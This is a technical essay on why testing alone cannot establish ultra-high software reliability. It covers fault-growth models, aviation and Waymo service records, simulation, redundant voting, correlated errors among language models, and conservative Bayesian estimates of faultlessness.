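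The ceiling is pessimistic. A program reaches it only if all 100 faults have the same rate, 1/*t*. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults are spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, the expected failure rate is about 4.2 times lower than the ceiling. That reduces the 37 billion hours to about 9 billion, which is still about a million years.

The testing time needed falls in direct proportion to the number of faults at the start. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) reports that good practice at the time left less than one fault per thousand lines of delivered code. The best results Ladkin knew of came from the company Praxis, whose smart card security project had 0.04 faults per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would have four faults. By Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, it would still need 1.5 billion hours of testing, or 170,000 years.

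The formula can also be used to work out how few faults a program must start with to meet a target. With a million hours of testing, a project can guarantee the aviation target only if the expected number of faults at the start is below 0.003. About 997 out of 1,000 such programs would have to contain no faults. Bishop and Bloomfield extended their theory to programs of this kind in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). But a million hours of testing can't show that a program is this likely to be faultless, so the confidence would have to come from its design.

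Bishop and Bloomfield checked their ceiling against several sets of failure records. One came from an experiment in which testers ran three versions of a program side by side and found 31 faults. Most of the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum, and a repair had caused the one failure that came far earlier than the minimum. In software for telephone exchanges, the average time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but the average dropped after extensive use, apparently because new exchanges used the software in new ways. These checks have a weakness, since Bishop and Bloomfield counted the faults in hindsight, and an engineer making a real prediction would need the number before the faults turned up. For the industrial records, they increased the number of known faults by half.

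### Evidence from debugging experiments

An ordinary debugging record contains only one history for each program, with the faults appearing in an order determined by chance. To get more histories, Nagel and Skrivan (1982), working at Boeing under a NASA contract, debugged the same programs many times, as they describe in *Software reliability*. Two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. A computer fed each program random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an older program that people had already used for some time. When the new program failed, the experimenters recorded the fault, corrected it and continued. At the end of a run, they put all the original faults back and started again with new random inputs.

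Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, continued the experiment with more programmers and another problem. They debugged each program 50 times, which let them estimate a separate failure rate for each fault. In one program, the most frequent fault caused a failure in about half of all executions and the rarest in about six per million. Nagel and Skrivan had already concluded from such differences that many popular growth models were invalid. The differences contradict Jelinski and Moranda's model, which assumes that all faults have the same failure rate.

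The experimenters also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of repairs increased, which means that each repair divided the failure rate by roughly the same factor. A programmer with over 20 years' experience started from a much lower failure rate than her junior colleagues on the same problem, but the slope of her line was similar. Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) reports two further replications by other teams and says that replication is very rare in software engineering. *An experiment in software reliability*, a NASA study of radar-tracking programs, also found an approximately straight line and large differences between faults.

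Butler and Finelli asked what would happen if the line continued all the way to ultra-high reliability. For a program called A1, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 at the start and 0.00077 by the sixth fault. The best-fitting line is

ln *p* = 0.2358 − 1.415*n*

where *p* is the chance per input that the *n*th fault shows itself. Each repair thus divides the failure rate by about 4.1. The target in their flight-control example was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line drops below that value at the 24th fault, so programmers must remove 23. The 23rd would appear once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and at ten inputs a second the testers would wait 340,000 years for it.

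Across the six programs in the original experiment, the number of faults to remove ranged from 9 to 58, and the wait for the last one ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The waits are this long because the last fault that needs removing is only somewhat more frequent than the target allows, and a fault exactly at the target would take 1.14 million years to appear. A program that improves very quickly needs fewer repairs, but its testers still have to wait for a fault nearly that rare.

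None of these waits is a usable forecast. Nagel and colleagues later corrected some errors in the data for A1. A line fitted to the corrected figures still requires the removal of 23 faults, but the wait for the last one grows from 340,000 years to about 950,000. Such sensitivity is to be expected when a line fitted to six points is extended across eleven orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli assumed that the line would continue only to show that the method fails even if it does. They also considered a slower system receiving one input a minute, with testing a thousand times faster than real time. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the wait for the last fault was still between 19 and 66 years.

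### Evidence from systems under development and in use

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in test records from a military-style command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the average time to the next failure at various points during debugging.

| Failures so far | Total running time in testing (seconds) | Estimated average time to next failure (seconds) | Ratio |
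|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. After 130 failures, the program still failed about every 18 minutes. If the same trend continued, each tenfold increase in the average time to failure would take about 80 times as much testing.

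That is much worse than Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, in which ten times the testing lowers the ceiling tenfold. The two results are compatible because a program can start well below its ceiling and drift towards it. On average, the ratio in the last column cannot exceed *N*/e, so it must eventually stop rising. A ratio of 70 implies that the program began with at least 190 faults, and that about 60 or more remained after 130 successful repairs.

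In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM used a large database of customers' problem reports to study rare faults. He sorted the faults of nine products into eight classes, according to how long a fault would take on average to cause a failure. He estimated statistically that about a third of the faults in every product belonged to the rarest class, in which each fault would cause a failure once in some 5,000 years of running.

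Adams's third is a share of faults, not failures, so these data don't support Ladkin's conclusion that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. Rare faults cause few failures. In the first product on the list, before any repairs, the rarest class would account for less than 1 per cent of failures. The two most frequent classes contained only about 2 per cent of the faults but would cause about two-thirds of the failures, so repairing those few faults makes a great difference to users.

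The rare faults matter when the target is very strict. Suppose a program with the same mix starts with 1,000 faults, and programmers remove all but the rarest class. About 340 faults remain, and together they would cause a failure about once every 15 years, or 130,000 hours. Few office computers are that reliable, but the failure rate is still nearly 8,000 times the aviation target. Programmers would have to find the remaining faults one at a time.

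### Repairs that go wrong

Programmers sometimes fail to remove a fault, and sometimes create a new one while trying. According to Littlewood and Strigini, most growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the setbacks. A model can easily allow for useless repairs by including the probability that a repair changes nothing. A repair that creates a new fault is much harder to model because there is no upper limit on the damage the new fault could do.

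Suppose a growth curve gives a program a failure rate of one per million hours after its latest repair, but one repair in 50 introduces a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then 21 failures per million hours, 20 of which come from the chance that the latest repair introduced such a fault.

Past repairs may give a rough idea of how often programmers make mistakes in repairs. But Littlewood thinks only a long period of running without a failure caused by a particular repair can justify high confidence in it. For nuclear protection systems, whose modest reliability targets make long tests possible, he thinks this is probably a more serious objection than diminishing returns. It is also why he treats a repaired program as a new one. The concern is greater for changes that can affect much more than the original fault, such as retraining a neural network.

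Bishop and Bloomfield worry less about bad repairs because they consider reliability over a longer period. If a repair at time *t*₁ introduces a fault, the fault adds at most 1/(e(*t* − *t*₁)) to the expected failure rate at a later time *t*. After the program has run for a long time, this is almost the same as the limit for an original fault. But just after the repair, *t* − *t*₁ is close to zero, so the formula gives no useful limit. Littlewood is concerned with this case, where a team repairs the last known fault and wants to release the program the next day. Poor diagnosis has a more lasting effect. If programmers need to see three failures to find each fault, the limit triples.

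Large systems may reach a plateau, where further repairs no longer improve reliability. Adams's figures help explain how. Averaged over all the faults in his first product, a fault causes a failure about once in 96 years, roughly 50 times as often as a fault in the rarest class. Suppose only faults in the rarest class remain, and new faults resemble the original mix. If more than one repair in 50 introduces a new fault, the repairs make the program less reliable on average, at least until testers find the new faults.

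The plateau is permanent only if new faults appear as fast as programmers remove old ones. If one repair in ten introduces a fault, 100 original faults lead to about 111 in total, which raises Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling by only 11 per cent. But a large system also receives new features, each with its own faults. Littlewood shows the failure record of a system in use that had improved to about one failure in 100 hours after several hundred failures. He could not tell whether its failure rate was approaching zero or a level above zero.

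### Where growth models predict well

Growth models are much more useful for a program that is allowed to fail once a week or once a year. Littlewood and Strigini write that accurate predictions are now possible in many such cases, provided the tests match the operational profile. No one can tell in advance which model will suit a particular program, but engineers can apply several to the same record and see which has predicted best.

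After each failure, a model estimates the probability that the next one will occur within any given time. If the model is sound, about half of the failures should occur within the time to which it gave a 50 per cent chance, and about a tenth within the time to which it gave a 10 per cent chance. Few methods of assessing safety can be checked so often and so directly. If failures keep occurring sooner than predicted, the model is too optimistic, and the engineers can correct for the error or choose another model.

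These predictions have been fairly good but inconsistent. Nagel and colleagues tried three ways of forecasting a program's next failure rate from its history. The upper limit given by one method held in all 14 cases but was rather conservative. The best estimates from the other two fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval around the measured rate only 53 and 67 per cent of the time. Bishop and Bloomfield made a longer-term prediction. They used a count of faults and the telephone exchange software's initial failure rate, about one failure a day, to predict, within a factor of three, its improvement to about one failure a year.

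Growth models can also be used in safety-critical work. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) combined reliability predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that this could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. Increasing trust is a more modest aim than proving a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

A model can be checked against its past predictions only where there are failures to compare them with. A model that has accurately predicted the failures of a program that fails once a week remains untested at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and testing it at that rate would take billions of hours of running. Littlewood and Strigini therefore attribute the limit to a shortage of information, and they do not expect better models to overcome it.

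### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in reliability differently in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, a product that works 99 per cent has two, and so on. In Karpathy's experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, and he said that more remained.

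A program can need the same number of repairs for each additional nine of reliability even though each nine takes ten times as much testing as the one before. On Butler and Finelli's line for program A1, every three nines take about five repairs, however reliable the program already is. But at ten inputs a second, the wait for the next failure grows a thousandfold with every three nines.

| Failure rate per input | Next fault to find | Expected wait for it |
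|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5th | 100 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 10th | 28 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 15th | 3.2 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 20th | 3,200 years |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 25th | 3.2 million years |

Karpathy was talking about the engineering work needed to achieve another nine, while Bishop and Bloomfield's formula concerns how many hours a system must run before its developers can count on that nine. A carmaker may not notice the difference while its fleet is growing, because ten times as many cars supply ten times as many hours. A developer that releases a product in stages gains running time in the same way. If the fleet stops growing, each further nine takes ten times longer to find and confirm than the last, even if the repairs are no harder.

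Karpathy's rule is also based on only two or three nines of reliability, where the problem hardly arises. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day will have a one-in-a-thousand failure about ten times a day, but a one-in-a-billion failure only once every 270 years on average.

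## What the service records of aircraft and self-driving cars show

Millions of people fly safely every day on airliners whose software nobody could have tested for a billion hours, so airliners seem to be a counterexample to these limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a mistake in verification, the stage at which engineers check that the finished system meets its safety requirements. The methods are fairly ordinary. Engineers review the code, scan it for errors with software tools, and run tests, with very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

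Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in the requirements instead. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, and when the sensor gave false readings, it repeatedly pushed the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody had dealt with how likely a fault in one sensor was or how dangerous it would be.

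On this account the program did what its specification required. An oracle written from the same specification would have passed each of those nose-down commands, however long the test. But the crashes still count as failures, because a system must not fly an aircraft into the ground. The record therefore supports only the narrower claim that the industry is very good at making software match its requirements, but less good at getting the requirements right.

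A record without accidents is also not a record without failures. Pilots and backup systems can rescue an aircraft when its software misbehaves.

### What fleet hours prove

Accident-free flying puts an upper limit on the rate of catastrophic failures, by the same 3/λ rule as for tests. The table uses Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day, and the longest operational life that Bloomfield and Rushby's figures imply for a single aircraft type.

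| Record without a catastrophic failure | Flight hours | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 aircraft for one year | 3.3 million | 1 in 1.1 million hours |
| 1,000 aircraft for 30 years | 100 million | 1 in 33 million hours |
| Every flight of a very successful type | 1.5 billion | 1 in 500 million hours |

Even the longest service record falls short of the aviation target by a factor of two. That record is complete only when the last aircraft retires, and none of it existed when the first passengers flew.

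Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the number of failure-free hours claimed for an aircraft type can grow with its fleet. A new type has only a few aircraft in its first year, so it may need to fly about 100,000 hours without failure rather than a billion. Each year's flying then supports a claim about the next year's larger fleet. But a failure-free record on its own gives only even odds of flying the same number of hours again without failure, which is not enough for a growing fleet. The scheme works only if certification has already given good reason to believe that the software has no dangerous faults.

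Each flight hour also tests only one version of the software. Suppose a manufacturer issues ten versions for a type of aircraft, and each flies 150 million hours without a catastrophic failure. If engineers treat each revision as a new program, as Littlewood recommends, each version's record supports only a claim of at most one failure in 50 million hours. Adding up the hours of all versions, or of all airliners, gives good evidence that the industry usually produces safe software, but weaker evidence about the next version it releases. Better records would help engineers judge that next version from past ones. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described engineers' failure to document the results of two decades of software use, and the methods used to build and check the software, as an important missed opportunity.

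### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

Self-driving cars have the most complete public record of any AI system. Operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes its mileage.

In 2016, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare its injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles would be enough. Human drivers in the US had killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the probability of a death in any one mile, the classical bound at 95 per cent confidence requires this many miles without a death:

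*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

For *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it allows no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure their fatality rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The precision depends on the number of deaths, and this level requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' true rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing that they are better, and 11 billion would give an 80 per cent chance.

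| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5 per cent better, the distance needed to show it from deaths would rise to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety".

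The largest of these distances are based on a small improvement over human drivers. If the cars instead caused 80 per cent fewer deaths, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of passing a test of 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths. Passing would show an improvement at 95 per cent confidence.

Before starting, the tester must choose how many deaths to allow. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of automated driving, uses the same formula as Kalra and Paddock for a test without failures. A tester who sees a failure may not simply extend the test, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass. The route must also cover enough of the hazards the car will meet, including those nobody has identified yet.

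### What Waymo's record shows so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first example. It drove about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026.

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

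| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's own researchers reported similar results earlier in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports their finding of 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and a later comparison over 56.7 million miles in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, carried out by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. The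 reductions were nearly as large when the comparison was with drivers of new cars with modern safety features.

The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85 per cent in the 56.7-million-mile paper, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It rose to 92 per cent at 170 million miles and is now 95 per cent. Chance could explain the whole change, since the latest figure is based on about three crashes. That count could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify injuries as serious and marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived.

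Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the record would fall just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test planned to allow one death would have to run for 435 million miles to reach that confidence.

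By early 2028, Waymo could reach the 580 million miles needed to show a large reduction in deaths, if it drives roughly 200 million miles a year. At that pace, showing a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers would take about 140 years, because it requires 27.5 billion miles without a death. Showing that the cars meet the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take about 375 years, because it requires 75 billion miles, assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour.

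### What counts as a crash

These intervals don't account for doubts about the comparison itself. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figures on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that crashes less often than the average may still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver.

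Waymo counts every crash in which its car was moving or stopped in traffic and touched something, whoever was at fault. This makes its record look worse than its driving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 someone hit it from a different direction. A death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, is a similar case. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), another car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

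The rule can also leave out a Waymo's mistake. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it was not approved for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes the crash. Understanding AI concluded that Waymo's cars nearly always erred by being too cautious, and that their worst mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place.

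Police reports of crashes by human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo's rule keeps the two sets of figures comparable. But an engineer needs a different count to measure how often the car does something it must not do.

### Software updates and new cities

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. In an email exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini noted this assumption but defended the conclusion that a developer whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety.

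Developers update the cars and send them to new places while collecting the data. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) still accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation in some cases, such as when a simple, separate safety system stops the car and prevents most accidents, whichever version of the main software is running. But they would not assume a constant rate after developers thoroughly retrain a neural network or move the cars to another country. They also advise against basing safety claims on the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over from test cars, though they find such trends useful for planning.

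Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases, because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyse. The total is a fair measure of how its cars have affected road safety so far, but not of how safe the newest release is. To assess that, the company relies on a separate approval process before each release. Suppose a release stays on the road for three months and drives 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have on average about 190 injury crashes, ten crashes with a serious injury or worse, and half a death. Researchers could therefore tell quickly whether the release causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, but the next release will replace it long before they can say much about deaths.

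Results also vary between cities. Human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but fewer than two in Phoenix. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate by between 65 per cent, in Los Angeles, and 90 per cent, in San Francisco. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles by June 2026. It had no serious-injury crashes there, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

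In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tried to calculate how much evidence an old record provides about safety in new conditions. In their example, a car has driven in a city through the winter without a failure and is about to drive there in summer. For each season, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 driving scenarios. She is 90 per cent confident that it is at least as safe in summer as in winter. She wants to claim that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

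After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and no winter record, she can be at least 84 per cent confident of the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90 per cent. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point more winter driving adds almost nothing. These figures depend on the numbers in the example, but the old record clearly deserves some credit, though far less than full credit.

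Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly restricts its statistical results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations. In a method that Feng and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, the simulated cars around the test car make dangerous manoeuvres much more often than real drivers do.

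Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1 per cent of those cases. An ordinary simulation then has to run about a million encounters to produce one crash. If the simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous, a crash occurs about every 200 encounters, or 5,000 times as often.

The tester must then correct for the extra danger. Each crash counts not as one but as the real probability of the situation divided by its probability in the simulator. Here the weight is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. One crash in 200 encounters, multiplied by this weight, gives one in a million again. In general,

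crash rate = average over all simulated encounters of (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise) × (real probability / simulated probability)

The tester still needs about 96 crashes to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, but collecting them takes about 19,000 encounters instead of 96 million.

The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the real-world probabilities used in the formula. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the tester believes, the estimate is ten times too low. A situation missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs on the road. More simulated driving cannot correct either mistake. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. That is close to the 11 billion that Kalra and Paddock said were needed, but a simulated mile is as strong evidence as a real one only if the simulator accurately reproduces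 everything that affects crashes.

The simulator must also represent what the car's sensors detect. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning module of Autoware Universe, a free driving program, over about 6,000 simulated episodes. The program crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave it the exact positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test could not include crashes caused by misreading a camera image. A rate of one crash every 240 miles is also easy to measure on a road. The test therefore gives little reason to trust a simulator's estimate of a rate as low as one death in 100 million miles.

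Engineers can use service records to check a simulator's predictions against the crashes that a fleet actually has. After 271 million miles, they could do this fairly well for Waymo's injury crashes, but not for its fatal ones.

Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid crashes that people have, but the test does not cover new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

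### Who bears the risk

On public roads, a self-driving car encounters its real operational profile, including situations nobody thought to simulate. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Four months later, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Service can also expose a wrong requirement, as the 737 MAX crashes did, because people recognize a disaster even when the system meets its specification.

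Use in service reveals that a system is dangerous much sooner than it can confirm that one is safe. A self-driving car ten times as deadly as a human driver would cause its first death after about 9 million miles on average, but it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is no deadlier than a human driver.

Other road users provide this evidence, usually without agreeing to. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reported that the child had minor injuries and that federal regulators had opened an investigation. If the cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would have died over the 275 million miles needed to show that they match the human fatality rate.

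Waymo argues that delaying self-driving cars also leads to deaths. It cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting until they were much safer. By early 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The argument is persuasive now that this record exists, but the first passengers and pedestrians had to rely on other evidence that the cars were safe.

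Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, and rules that regulators revise as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that society might openly accept a less strict target for some systems early in their service life. Both proposals assume that early failures will be small enough to learn from. A fatal car crash usually kills one or two people, and the operator can then withdraw or repair the whole fleet. If a single failure could kill thousands, operators would learn of the danger from the service record only after those people had died.

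## What redundancy and design evidence add to testing

When one failure could kill thousands of people, operators need strong grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service, and testing can supply only some of them. Engineers look for the rest in redundancy, by building several versions that can compensate for one another's failures, and in design careful enough that the system may have no dangerous faults.

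### Programs that vote

Suppose three teams each write a program for the same task, and a simple circuit outputs any answer that at least two of the programs give. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures were independent, two or more programs would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. We could then get around the limits of testing, because it takes 3 million failure-free runs to show that one program fails less than once in a million, and we could calculate the system's much lower failure rate by multiplying.

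The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently. Checking that directly would mean running the three programs together about a trillion times, the test the engineers hoped to avoid. In a 1980s experiment on less reliable programs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, conclude from experiments like this one that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more than once in a million.

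Programmers who never meet can still make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Three programmers writing software for the car park machine would all handle an ordinary afternoon stay correctly, but each might mishandle a stay on the night the clocks go back. If one program fails on a randomly chosen input, that input is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

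Let θ be the chance that a separately written program fails on a particular input. Two such programs both fail on it with probability θ², so over all inputs

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hard, each program has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on an easy one. Each program still fails once in a million runs, but two or more of the three now fail together once in 34 million runs, about 10,000 times as often as under independence.

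The voting system in this example is still 34 times more reliable than a single program. Littlewood and Rushby likewise think it unfair to treat the experiments as evidence against redundancy. Knight and Leveson's own results showed considerable benefits on average, and Airbus flight controls that use diverse software have flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure. But engineers lack a way to estimate how much redundancy has improved a particular system.

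### Correlated errors among language models

A developer can also add redundancy by asking several language models the same question, but the models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

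Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But accurate models' mistakes were also more alike than those of weak models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. They cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that found the same thing. A developer who picks the best available models for a panel may therefore get less diversity than they would expect from models made by different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

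Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often two models fail together. They do matter for voting, because if two wrong models agree, their answer can win. If they disagree, the vote may produce no majority, and the system can stop or call a person.

Shared mistakes also make a language model a worse oracle. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers. There may be few such questions for the very rare failures that matter here.

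### The probability of faultlessness

Because redundancy improves reliability by an unknown amount, engineers also rely on evidence about the design. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, 69 for the next level down and 26 for the lowest of the four levels. Most of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code. It's hard to see how this could establish a failure rate, and *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) finds no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions achieves a particular one.

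They propose using this evidence to support a *probability of faultlessness* instead, which is the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure (the literature often calls it the "probability of perfection"). Careful design supports this probability because the precautions aim to leave no faults at all, and in a simple product they may succeed. A flight-control program with a misspelt warning message could still count as faultless, since the misspelling isn't dangerous. A system can also have a dangerous fault while doing what its specification requires, as the MCAS function on the 737 MAX did.

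A faultless system never fails, however long it runs. If *P* is the probability of faultlessness and *q* is the chance that a faulty version fails on any one demand, then

P(no failure in *n* demands) = *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 per cent sure that it will never fail, an assessor could show either that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands or that it has a 90 per cent probability of being faultless. The probability of being faultless also carries over to a new operational profile if the possible demands and the correct responses to them stay the same.

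A 90 per cent probability that an aircraft design is fault-free would not, on its own, satisfy most passengers. If the other 10 per cent of designs crashed once in 100 flights, each early flight on a new type would have a one in 1,000 chance of crashing. The assessor therefore also needs evidence about how a faulty version would behave.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Failure-free testing can provide that evidence, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor's full prior for the failure rate of a faulty version. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply an accurate one. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities accurately because they soon find out whether they were right, but an expert on critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

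*Conservative Bayesian inference* therefore asks her for only part of her prior, such as the single number *P*, and assumes the worst about everything else. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that in the worst case, all faulty versions have the same failure rate. If the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and a faulty version would fail at a rate of λ per hour, then

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*))) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−λ*t*₀))

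The assessor calculates this for every possible λ and keeps the lowest answer.

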